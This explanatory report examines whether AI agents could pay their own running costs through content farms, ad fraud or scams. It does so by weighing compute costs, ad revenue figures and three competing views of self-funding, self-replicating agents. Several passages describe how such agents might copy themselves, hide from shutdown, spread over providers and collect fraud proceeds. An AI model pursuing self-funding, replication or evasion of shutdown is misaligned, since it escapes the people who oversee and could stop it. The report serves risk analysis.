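# What automated online money-making schemes show about self-funding AI agents

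## What self-funding means and how online advertising pays

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that earns enough to cover its own running costs. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can browse websites, write and run code, and use paid services as well as answer questions. At present, a person or company nearly always pays for the computers an agent runs on, and the agent stops when they stop paying. Some AI safety researchers worry about self-funding agents because withdrawing a sponsor's money would no longer stop them.

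Software already earns a good deal of money online with little human attention. Content farms publish large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money. Click-fraud schemes charge advertisers for clicks that no interested person made. These schemes don't need an AI agent, but they are evidence on whether an agent could cover its costs this way.

### When an agent counts as self-funding

A fair test of self-funding is whether an agent keeps running without its operator, the person or company that runs it and keeps the profit. An agent that makes money trading cryptocurrency does not fund itself if its operator opened the accounts, pays for the server and adds money after losses.

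Whether an owner profits does not determine whether an agent is self-funding. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement that they compare to taxation. The agent keeps one wallet for its running costs and, when the balance passes a set threshold, sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with its developer. Such an agent would fund itself while enriching its developer, and it would keep running if the developer lost interest.

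Qu and colleagues, who argue that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility, sort agents into four levels. A Level 1 agent is a tool. It may carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end it by revoking a password. A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own money, for example through a cryptocurrency wallet, and its expected income at least matches its spending. This level corresponds to self-funding. The agent is still vulnerable because it runs in one place, and whoever hosts it can switch it off however much money it has.

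A Level 3 agent gets around this by copying itself. It rents new servers, moves its keys and memory to them and resumes work there. The line of copies survives as long as new ones start faster than people shut them down. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its strategies and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income disappears. Qu and colleagues call only this level "fully self-sovereign", since a developer could launch the agent and have no further involvement.

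Real agents need not reach these levels in order. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from 2026, describes a user who tells an agent to copy itself while she sleeps. The agent rents a server through her cloud account, and by morning two copies are running at her expense. The essay also lists free hosting plans that an agent could use for a while. An agent can therefore spread before it has earned any money, although someone eventually has to pay for its hosting.

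### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues put the threshold for Level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

On the left is expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week. On the right are the running costs over the same period:

- C_inf is inference, the cost of running the language model itself.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services that the agent calls on.
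- C_cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money that goes on failed attempts and repeats.

The last term is easy to underrate, because an agent that succeeds at one job in four pays for four attempts for every fee it collects. The terms also overlap somewhat. Qu and colleagues count charges for outside language models under tools and charges for model use under inference, so anyone applying the formula has to avoid counting the same bill twice. The formula also omits the cost of replacing accounts that platforms have banned, which is a routine expense for some of these schemes.

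The condition also concerns an average, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. A company can borrow to get through a bad month, but an agent with no credit stops when its balance reaches zero, even if the next month would have been excellent. It therefore needs reserves, which somebody has to give it or it has to earn before its bills are due.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, supposes that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, costs $1 an hour. The question is then whether an AI can earn $1 an hour, continuously and by itself. That comes to $24 a day, $168 a week or $8,760 a year. Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure from the developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations.

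$24 a day is a usable benchmark for what a modest agent must earn to pay for its computing. Tools, fees and failures add to that amount.

### Two kinds of agent, with different bills

The benchmark's accuracy depends mostly on whether the agent has to run its own model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware. An agent that runs its own weights rents that hardware by the hour. An API-only agent copies only its instructions and memory files, and pays a provider for access to a model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. *Personality Self-Replicators* credits the "API only" idea to RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute.

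*Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that define an agent on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, at about 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. A slow home connection of 10 megabits a second would upload the text files in well under a second and the weights in about nine days.

Providers bill API use by the token. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* explains that a token is a unit of text, about three or four characters of ordinary English, and that the company charges separately for tokens read and tokens written. Prices vary by model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the same as the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude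 Sonnet 5.5. On a budget of $24 a day, an agent that read nothing could therefore write 600,000 tokens with Fable 5.2 or 2.4 million with K3.1 Pro.

But at each step an agent typically sends the model its instructions and a record of its work so far, and the model writes a short reply. At Fable 5.2's full price, a step with 50,000 tokens of old text, 1,000 of new text and 1,000 of output costs about 45 cents, so a daily budget of $24 pays for about 53 steps. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for old text that it has kept in a cache. With all the old text cached, the same step costs just under 6 cents and $24 pays for about 410 steps, leaving aside any charge for filling the cache. An API-only agent can therefore cut its running costs severalfold just by caching old text.

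An agent that runs its own weights has to pay GPU rent instead. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists one provider's October prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares prices from completed rentals with advertised prices. Reported prices differ more for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest and most expensive chips. Akash Network reprints an August median, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a higher figure for late November.

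| Rented hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One L40S | $0.97 | $23 | Mills |
| One A100 | $1.35 | $32 | Mills |
| One H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $66 | EconoTimes |
| One H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $85 | EconoTimes |
| Eight B300s, August | $7.98 | $1,532 | Akash Network |
| Eight B300s, November | $10.85 | $2,083 | EconoTimes |

The table includes the last two rows because the best open models need that much hardware. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so an agent could in principle run them itself. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a recommended setup of 64 or more processors. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that the successor, K3.1 Pro, is a 1.56-terabyte file and runs on a single machine with eight B300s. Even that smaller setup costs 64 to 87 times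 the $24 benchmark.

The same model is much cheaper through an API because a provider spreads the cost of each machine over many customers, while a lone agent pays for the whole machine whether it is busy or idle. At K3.1 Pro's list price, $1,532 would buy about 153 million written tokens, or nearly 1,800 a second for a full day, which is far more than a single agent would write.

An agent can run its own weights for about $24 a day if it uses a small model, though a weaker model will probably earn less. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, gives the example of Google's Gemma 4 26B, which fits on one 16-gigabyte card in compressed form and writes 85 tokens a second on consumer hardware. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by the GPU price data seller Ornn, puts the computing cost of gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open model, at $0.12 per million written tokens on a fully loaded A100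 and $0.29 in a more ordinary case. A single agent would struggle to load a card as heavily as either figure assumes.

Prices are also mostly rising for agents that rent GPUs and falling for agents that buy tokens through an API. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median rent for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of that rise may reflect which chips were on the market at each date. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPU models from 2020 to 2023 and fell to $1.06 for older ones. Among token prices, Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it, and K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3. For now, an API-only agent can cover its costs more easily, but it depends on a provider that can close its account.

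### How an advertiser's money reaches a website

Content farms and click fraud both make money from advertising. The owner of a recipe site, for example, called the publisher, adds an advertising company's code to the site's pages. When a visitor opens a page, the code signals that an ad slot is empty, and an ad exchange (an automated marketplace for ad space) sends out a bid request. This message offers the slot for auction and describes the page, the device and any data the exchange has about the visitor. Advertisers' software sends back bids within a fraction of a second, the winner's ad appears, and the exchange records a view. This process is called programmatic advertising.

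A bid request is only an offer to sell an ad slot. Several exchanges may offer the same slot, and many slots go unsold, so a scheme that produces a billion bid requests a day makes fewer than a billion sales.

Advertisers mostly pay per thousand views or per click. The exchange and the other firms in between keep a share, and the rest goes into the publisher's balance. The advertising company normally removes views and clicks it judges invalid, waits for the balance to pass a minimum, and pays about once a month into a payout account whose holder has usually had to pass an identity check. On video and social platforms, one company hosts the material, sells the ads and pays the creator a share, but the steps happen in much the same order.

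In an invented example, if advertisers pay $3 per thousand views and the publisher receives $2 of it, earning the $24 a day needed to break even takes 12,000 ad views, or 4,000 page visits with three ads on each page. If the publisher instead receives 40 cents a click, 60 clicks are enough. One click is then worth as much as 200 views, which partly explains why people fake clicks. Real prices vary widely with the country, the subject and the type of ad.

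An agent also needs enough money to keep running until the first advertising payment arrives. If that takes seven weeks from the first ad, an agent that spends $24 a day needs $1,176 when the first ad runs.

A content farm is the publisher in this chain. It fills a site or channel with material that costs almost nothing to make and draws visitors from search engines and social media. The visitors may be real, in which case the advertiser gets genuine views of an ad on a poor page. In click fraud, software, a network of hijacked devices or hired people load the page and click instead, and the advertiser pays for an audience that has no interest in the product. The fraudster may own the site or sell the false traffic to someone who does, such as the operator of a content farm with too few readers. Some click fraud is meant only to drain a competitor's advertising budget. It earns nothing from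 the ad company, so it is relevant to self-funding only when someone pays for it as a service.

### What kind of evidence the schemes offer

A profitable content farm shows that someone can earn money from online advertising, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent could do so with no person behind it. Usually a person has opened the payout account, passed the identity check, put up the first money and dealt with the platform when something went wrong. This work may take an hour a month, but if the scheme fails without it, a high degree of automation elsewhere is little evidence that an agent could fund itself.

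The record also makes these schemes look more profitable than they usually are, because prosecutors and journalists write about the ones that grew large or got caught and rarely about the thousands of sites that earned a few dollars. There is an opposite bias too, because few court cases will involve channels that earn too little to attract people but could still let an agent break even. A person gives up on a site that earns $30 a day after costs because that won't cover the rent, but it would be enough for an agent that needs $24 a day.

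Published figures also measure different things. Some report gross income, which is everything a scheme takes in, and others report net income, which is what remains after costs. Others report advertisers' losses, which are usually the largest of the three. Suppose, again with made-up amounts, that advertisers pay $100 for fake views. The firms in between might keep $35, leaving the fraudulent site with $65 gross. If the site spends $40 on false traffic and servers, it nets $25, which several people may have to split. Reporting the $100 as the scheme's profit would overstate it fourfold. Loss estimates can be even higher when they include what companies spend on fraud protection, since none of that money goes to the fraudsters.

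The left side of the break-even condition should contain only gross income, with the agent's own costs on the other side. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post describing an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They give no running costs. If the agent used $1 of computing every hour, the week cost $168 and left $32 for everything else. If it only paid an API for the text, at about 1,000 written tokens a post, the bill would be nearer $20 at K3.1 Pro's price or $80 at Fable 5.2's, leaving a much wider margin. The income covers a single week, which is too short to show whether the blog posts kept earning or how the platform treated the account afterwards.

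## Three views on whether AI agents could support themselves

A result like the blog agent's $200 week is consistent with three views about self-funding agents. The low-bar view is that an agent's bills are so small that some agents will soon cover them. The countermeasures view is that platforms, hosting companies and police will keep closing the accounts of agents that have no legal standing, and those agents will fall behind rivals with more money and computing power. The ownership view is that any profitable agent will have an owner who takes the surplus, so the people running such agents are the more immediate concern.

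### The low-bar view

Charbel-Raphael Segerie set out the low-bar view in May 2024 in the essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. On this view, an AI no longer needs a sponsor if it can steadily earn the $1 an hour that a GPU costs. If it earns more than that, it can rent a second GPU and run a copy that also earns money, leading to "something like an exponential process".

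Segerie expects the number of copies to level off but doubts that anyone could get it back to zero. The argument assumes that the model's weights are public or have leaked, so anyone could download and relaunch it. A copy could also lie dormant on a home computer. The copies best at avoiding shutdown would leave the most descendants, so the population would get harder to remove. Segerie gave a 60% chance that agents able to hide and resist shutdown would lead to a gradual loss of control, and guessed that people had between six months and five years to prepare.

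The step from $1 an hour to independence is little more than arithmetic. Every later step in the argument depends on the income lasting, and Segerie gives no example of an AI with a lasting income.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, which the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax posted in March 2026, gives a reason to think AI agents could support themselves. Agents should be able to compete at any task they can do, because "they can afford to work for much less than a human". If a job normally pays a person $20, an agent could charge $4 and cover its $24 daily computing bill with six jobs a day.

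The post lists ways people have already tried to make agents earn money, including prediction markets, gig work, cryptocurrency launches and ordinary job applications. Entertainment, scams and donations are other possibilities, and once some agents have money, others can earn or steal it from them. Many of the attempts fail, as eggsyntax concedes. Reports of success are also hard to trust because some people are selling guides to making money with OpenClaw. People might help an agent for pay or out of conviction. The creator of the Automaton project, for example, wants to release self-replicating agents.

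A comment under *Personality Self-Replicators* explains how agents with little money and poor judgment might still persist. Suppose one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, buys 500 million tokens of model use. A parent agent could give the whole sum to one copy, or a hundredth of it to each of 100 copies. Each of the 100 would have about 5 million tokens to find an income, and a thief who emptied one wallet would leave 99 others. Splitting the money works only if the same trick doesn't empty every wallet, which is a real risk for copies that share the same instructions and model. The budget is also tight, because an agent that reads 51,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step would use up 5 million tokens in 96 steps.

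Qu and colleagues set an even lower bar. They accept the objection that, in the near term, an agent's costs will exceed anything it can earn without a sponsor. But they argue that an agent only needs to be "profitable in narrow task domains or during intermittent operating periods", and that the number of such niches grows as models get cheaper to run.

Intermittent work suits an API-only agent well. Its files cost almost nothing to store, so it can save its reserves by not buying tokens when it has no work, provided that something restarts it later. A narrow niche is risky, however, because a single rule change can close it. Qu and colleagues make this point about existing agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. Most of these agents depend on one source of revenue, typically the sale of meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value comes from jokes and online attention.

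Qu and colleagues also report that, as of April 2026, small mistakes early in a long job tended to build up until the result was unusable, and agents that rewrote their own instructions often got worse at things they could already do. They found no thorough benchmark that measured income and running costs together, so a high score on a task did not show that doing it would be profitable.

Their main evidence that agents can't earn much quickly became outdated. They cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent at that level would still fail on more than half of its projects and have to pay for the failed attempts. But it is no longer a good argument against the low-bar view to say that agents can't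 do work worth paying for.

### What the size of existing fraud adds

An agent could also earn money by breaking the law. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, used the size of existing fraud to argue that money is not a serious obstacle. Its researchers first thought that agents might struggle to earn enough to expand, but later concluded that even fairly weak agents could bring in significant revenue in many areas.

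METR's example is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company's staff to send a payment. METR estimates that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to such agents growing until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people.

We can check METR's estimate against the FBI's latest annual figures, which cover 2025. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts total reported losses from internet crime that year at $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, lists $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $2.1 billion for fake technical and customer support. The news site CyberScoop gives almost $3.05 billion for business email compromise, and 5% of that is about $150 million, somewhat less than METR's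 estimate.

Unreported losses could make up the difference. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true US losses for 2025 were $148.2 billion, more than seven times what people reported to the FBI. That multiple covers all online crime, and businesses may report their losses more or less often than individuals do.

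Even the lower figure is far more than an agent costs to run. Reported losses from business email compromise are about 350,000 times an agent's annual cost of $8,760. The average online fraud complaint involved about $39,000, enough to run an agent for more than four years, although a few very large losses raise that average.

But victims' losses overstate what a newcomer would earn, as they do in advertising fraud. Some of the money never reaches the criminals. The FBI's recovery team froze hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the annual report. The rest has to cover the cost of failed attempts and pay the people who receive and move the money. A newcomer would also have to compete with experienced gangs, and METR's 5% is an untested assumption about how well agents would do.

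How victims pay also affects whether an agent could collect the money alone. CyberScoop reports that victims of business email compromise mostly lose money through wire transfers, which go to bank accounts that someone has normally passed an identity check to open. Money from investment and technical support scams moves mainly in cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank. Business email compromise, METR's example, is therefore one of the harder kinds of fraud for an agent to collect from alone. Investment fraud fits the argument better, and its losses are nearly three times as large.

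### The countermeasures view

Other AI safety researchers replied to Segerie that agents of this kind are much less threatening than they sound. Their first argument is that such an agent has a weak position in society. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an actor in its own right, and that an agent without a personal identity has trouble using ordinary banks. It can't go to court if a platform keeps its earnings. It has to work at the edges of the economy and hide from people who want to shut it down, and the computing it uses to hide earns nothing.

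Current agents may be worse at hiding than at most other work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. The same agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth and understanding what an adversary would do. An agent needs all of these to keep an account open while a platform's fraud team is looking for it. Developers have released stronger models since June, so the gap may have narrowed.

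Agents become easier to detect as they grow. A small agent looks much like any other rented server that sends requests to a language model, while one that spends millions of dollars on computing has to get past the banks, cloud companies and police forces that look for large criminal organisations. Segerie's critics accept that online crime is hard to stop, but they think it would be fairly easy to stop criminals' agents from paying for computing.

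The critics add that an agent on the run would have to keep improving. AI companies train better models every few months, with far more computing than such an agent could rent, and the people defending websites and bank accounts use those models. An agent that didn't improve would lose whatever advantage it started with. Meanwhile, companies and governments will give millions of other AI systems important work, including research on AI itself. A system with harmful goals could do more damage from one of those positions than from a rented server. The critics agree, however, that AI far more capable than people could overcome all of these obstacles.

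They also think some readers have misunderstood research on autonomous replication as a prediction of how AI would cause harm. Researchers first proposed replication mainly as a benchmark, because the ability to replicate is easier to measure than more dangerous abilities and tends to rise along with them. Both sides accept that the benchmark is useful, since a model that can't rent and pay for a server is unlikely to manage anything much worse on its own.

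Most of these arguments are about whether self-funding agents would matter. They are less relevant to whether one agent could cover its own costs, which takes far less money and attracts far less attention than competing with an AI company. An agent years behind the best models could still earn $24 a day writing product descriptions.

Researchers closer to Segerie's position dispute the claim that computing would be easy to cut off. Suitable GPUs are spread around the world in gaming computers and small data centres, and some sellers ask for very little identification. An agent could pay people to buy hardware for it. It could also divide its operation into many separate groups, so that discovering one wouldn't expose the others. These researchers don't expect such agents to control even 5% of the world's GPUs or to compete with a well-funded company, but they argue that governments might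 find it hard to shut them all down.

Qu and colleagues reach a similar position in their answers to objections. They argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-funding agents less common but can't rule them out, because an agent can spread its work over several providers and countries. They think legal liability would deter responsible developers more than anonymous or malicious ones. They reply to the objection that a few agents would be insignificant by arguing that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) also looked marginal at first.

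These answers support much of the critics' case, because if agents are rare due to countermeasures, then countermeasures already do most of what the critics expect. The comparison with malware is also imperfect because malware runs on computers that somebody else pays for. Its survival shows that unwanted software is hard to eradicate, but is little evidence that software can pay for its own computing. An agent that stole its computing could also persist without meeting the break-even condition, and cutting off its income wouldn't stop it.

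Another doubt is whether an agent could earn enough to pay for a model capable of keeping it going. A commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* who was running an OpenClaw agent for research found that it needed one of the most expensive models to be effective, and doubted that cryptocurrency scams would leave much profit after paying for the model. The agent was also passive and asked for permission before acting. In replies to other comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, and agreed that dependence on a few leading models gives their providers a powerful way to intervene. That protection weakens as models with public weights improve, because many companies can then sell access to the same model.

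### The ownership view

According to another reply to Segerie, agents could earn enough to support themselves. But an agent that can pay for its own computing can probably earn more than that, and whoever launched it has a strong incentive to keep the difference. There should therefore be many profitable agents with owners long before any agent supports itself alone.

The reply describes how an ordinary company might end up with agents that support themselves. The company sells an AI service, makes a profit and rents more computing. It lets its agents use records of what they did and earned to adjust their methods and earn more. Because setting up servers is tedious, it has the agents do that too. The agents now copy and adapt themselves, though staff can still switch off any that misbehave. According to the reply, businesses have already taken each of these steps separately and only have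 to combine them.

Competition between such companies would then make it hard for an agent with no owner to cover its costs. In an invented example, a day's work costs $24 in computing and customers pay $60 for it. The $36 margin attracts operators, who can start a hundred agents almost as easily as one. They undercut each other until the price of the work is close to $24, or their demand for GPUs raises the cost of computing until little margin remains. An agent with no owner pays at least as much for computing as the operators do, because large customers get discounts, and it also has to replace the accounts it loses. It therefore goes broke while the operators still make a small profit.

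This is the usual economic argument that free entry removes easy profits, and it is a serious problem for the low-bar view. Agents that work cheaply enough to undercut people can also undercut each other. A fee that looks attractive beside a freelancer's rate will fall once thousands of agents offer the same work.

The argument is weaker where operators choose not to enter. Few people would bother with a margin of $6 a day, but an operator with 1,000 such agents would make $6,000 a day. Small margins therefore protect an ownerless agent from competition only when each agent takes some human effort to run or the niche is too small for many of them. Crime is a more important exception. People who risk prison want a large reward, which keeps some profits in illegal markets high. An ownerless agent doesn't face that risk, so it could survive on a criminal income that a human operator would turn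 down.

Qu and colleagues give two reasons why a developer might release an independent agent anyway. Account suspensions and policy changes threaten an agent's income, so an agent that depends less on any one platform may earn more over time, and some of that income can still go to the developer. Other developers may release one as an experiment, with no interest in profit, as happened in the early days of Bitcoin.

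Qu and colleagues' predictions about money nevertheless support the ownership view. They describe three arrangements: each copy keeps all its earnings, each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer (taxation), or all the copies share one wallet that the developer set up. They expect the last two, which pay the developer, to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can also stop the copies from operating by withdrawing the money.

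Published fraud figures can't show how often an agent works without an owner. PYMNTS reports $893 million in AI-driven scams for 2025, which is consistent with the ownership view's prediction that people use AI to steal. But victims usually see only a message and a request for money, and can't tell whether a person is behind them.

Owned agents are less alarming in that a court can hold a company's managers responsible, and an AI system that sought power would first have to bribe, persuade or blackmail those managers. But they are also harder to ban, which makes them more alarming. A government could forbid the release of agents that copy themselves with no one in charge, but a growing company that automates its own servers never takes a step that clearly calls for a ban. Some owned agents might also lose their owners. An operator who dies, goes to prison or forgets about a scheme could leave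 behind an agent that still has money and working accounts.

### Questions that separate the views

The views lead to different predictions on four questions about any scheme that an agent might run.

| Question | Low-bar view | Countermeasures view | Ownership view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does income exceed cost? | Yes, in a few niches now and in more as computing gets cheaper | Only briefly, because bans and hiding use up the margin | Yes at first, until competing operators bring prices down |
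| Who supplies the audience or customers? | The agent attracts them with low prices and constant work | Platforms control access to them and shut the agent out | Operators buy or build an audience and point agents at it |
| Can an agent be paid? | Yes, in cryptocurrency or through a helper | Only in small sums, because larger ones lead to identity checks | The money goes to the owner's account |
| Does closure outpace rebuilding? | No, because copies are cheap and start quickly | Yes, especially once the agent grows | Not while a person is there to open new accounts |

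Some agents would be profitable under both the low-bar and ownership views, so profit alone can't show which is right. The two views differ on whether the income would continue after the operator stops being involved.

The question about audiences matters most for advertising. Writing 2,000 blog posts is cheap, but search engines and social platforms determine whether anyone sees them. A fraudster who fakes the readers needs devices and internet connections that look like those of real people. If getting an audience takes money, contacts or equipment that an agent can't obtain alone, cheap writing won't help it much.

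If an agent has to pay a person for help, a case for the low-bar view can become a case for the ownership view. An agent that fails an identity check might pay a person to open an account for it. That person could then keep the money or demand a larger share each month, and would soon have much of an owner's power over the agent.

The answers about income and account closure also depend on each other. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day, spends $24, and needs a week's running costs, $168, to start a copy. It saves $6 a day, so it needs 28 days to pay for the copy. If a platform closes its account in the third week, the agent leaves no copy, even though it made a profit every day. An agent with the same costs that earns $48 a day saves $168 in seven days, so platforms would have to act four times as fast to stop it from copying itself.

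## Do automated content farms earn more than they cost?

Some automated content farms probably earn more than they cost, but nobody seems to have published the accounts of one. Researchers have published counts of sites, the cost of making a page, and income estimates, most of which are an audience size multiplied by a guessed rate. We can use these figures to work out how many visitors a farm needs to break even. Making a page now costs so little that profit depends mainly on what the farm pays to attract them.

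### How many farms there are

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news websites, had found 3,006 "AI content farms" by March, more than double the number a year earlier. NewsGuard was finding another 300 to 500 a month. If that pace has held, the total is now between about 5,700 and 7,500. NewsGuard counts a site if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Detection software from Pangram Labs flags the sites, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives.

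A site can meet this definition without making money or even trying to. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites, about 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation called Storm-1516. A site with a busy human staff could also meet the definition. NewsGuard's tracking page, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), also lists the condition that the site publishes without significant human oversight, but the March announcement leaves this out. So the count is a poor measure of how many farms operate without people.

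Other counts are much higher because they cover different things. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that DeepSee, which compiles block lists for advertisers, classifies 221,194 domains as AI slop (careless, mass-produced AI content), up from 96,791 a year earlier. News Media Coalition's *Over 4,000 Fake AI News Sites Gaming Google Discover* reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach knew of 70 AI-written news sites in early 2024 and more than 4,000 by mid-2025. By July 2026 he had found over 15,000 in French alone.

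*He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports Manach's finding that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites. If they ran all 15,000, they would average more than 50 each. Most of the operators are specialists in getting pages to rank well in search engines, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). A person is therefore usually involved, but divides their time among dozens of sites.

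### What a page costs and how many views repay it

The best cost figures come from a network of more than 200 lifestyle sites whose operators mistakenly left the code and instructions for their AI system visible in the sites' pages. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) describe the network in *DV Exclusive* and call it AutoBait. They work for DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisers' ads appear.

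AutoBait's articles are slide shows. The operators pay about 4 cents a slide for AI-generated content, so the longest articles, at 56 slides, cost about $2.24 each. Each slide can hold eight ad banners, and new ads load every few seconds.

If a farm earns $5 per thousand page views, a page that costs $2.25 to make needs 450 views to break even. A plain text post of 1,000 output tokens needs far fewer, even with an expensive model, not counting the cost of input tokens.

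| What the income has to cover | Cost | Views needed at $5 per thousand | Views needed at $1 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text post, K3.1 Pro | $0.01 | 2 | 10 |
| Text post, Fable 5.2 | $0.04 | 8 | 40 |
| Longest AutoBait page | $2.25 | 450 | 2,250 |
| One day of a modest agent's computing | $24 | 4,800 | 24,000 |

The $5 rate is an assumption and could be too high or too low. Farms can crowd a page with ads. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* found one page that showed a reader 67 ads for the same brokerage in under ten minutes. Someone who clicked through all 56 slides of an AutoBait article could see 448 banner ads. At $2 per thousand ad views, that reader would bring in about 90 cents, and three such readers would cover the cost of the page. But most people presumably leave after a few slides, and many ad slots go unsold.

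Nagornov and colleagues write that once a page has covered its production cost, "everything else is pure margin". This leaves out whatever the operators pay to attract visitors. Even without that cost, the profit isn't obvious from the published figures. AutoBait has shown tens of millions of ads, and 10 million ads at $2 per thousand would earn $20,000. The researchers say a network like this can produce tens of thousands of pages a month, and 10,000 of the longest pages would cost about $22,400. AutoBait may well be profitable, since many of its pages are shorter and it may have shown far more than 10 million ads. But DoubleVerify, which sells protection against such sites, gives no income figure for it.

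The blog agent that Qu and colleagues cite earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 posts, or 10 cents a post. At $5 per thousand views, that is 20 views per post, or 40,000 in total. The agent could make a profit on so few views only because its posts were cheap to produce. If it had made 2,000 of AutoBait's longest pages instead, it would have spent about $4,500, which would take about five months to earn back at $200 a week.

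A few popular posts may also have earned most of the $200, with the rest earning little or nothing, so the average may not reflect a typical post. Qu and colleagues say the income came through a platform, which probably supplied some or all of the readers. An agent starting a new website would have to find its own readers.

### What AI-made video channels might earn

The largest income estimates are for video. The video-editing company Kapwing checked 15,000 YouTube channels, the top 100 trending in every country, and found 278 that it considered entirely AI slop. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* estimates that the most-viewed of these, Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, earns $4.25 million a year. Its estimate for Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel, is $4.04 million. Ammon News' *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* puts the 278 channels' combined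 income at about $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each on average.

Kapwing took its income figures in October 2025 from Social Blade, a website that estimates a channel's income by multiplying its views by an average rate. Kapwing didn't see any payments. Social Blade gives a range, and Kapwing used the midpoint, which can be many times the low end when the range is wide. If a range were $500,000 to $8 million, for example, the midpoint would be $4.25 million, more than eight times the low end.

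Kapwing's income estimates work out to about $2 per thousand views for each of the two leading channels and slightly less for the whole group, so they are essentially view counts multiplied by a roughly fixed rate. If Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views were mostly of short clips that paid 5 cents per thousand, the channel would have earned about $100,000 instead of the estimated $4.25 million. If YouTube didn't pay the channel at all, it would have earned nothing from ads. Kapwing says only that such channels may be making millions if they are collecting money for their views.

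An agent would need much less than these channels earn. It could cover $24 a day with 12,000 daily views at $2 per thousand, or 480,000 at 5 cents. But Kapwing started from lists of the most popular channels, so its average is almost no help in estimating what a new channel would earn.

A network traced by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence campaigns, shows more clearly how uneven the results are. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels that publish AI-made news videos, mostly about the war in Ukraine. The videos use synthetic voices and sometimes report invented events. On at least one channel, the operators had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in the video descriptions, which suggests that nobody was checking closely.

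Together the channels had more than 1.8 billion views, but one channel had over a billion of them. Subscriber counts ranged from 13 to more than a million, and views per video ranged from fewer than ten to millions. The 1.8 billion total may include views from before the channels used AI, since some accounts are years old and the operators seem to have repurposed them in 2025.

At Kapwing's implied rate of $2 per thousand views, the network's lifetime views would be worth about $3.6 million. At 5 cents per thousand, they would be worth $90,000, and the 25 smaller channels would have earned about $1,600 each over their lifetimes. DFRLab saw ads running on the videos but could not tell whether the operators received any of the money. Even a channel that does get paid can lose its income suddenly. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube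 closed 16 AI channels with 4.7 billion views, and Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that it stopped paying for such music in December.

### Where the visitors come from

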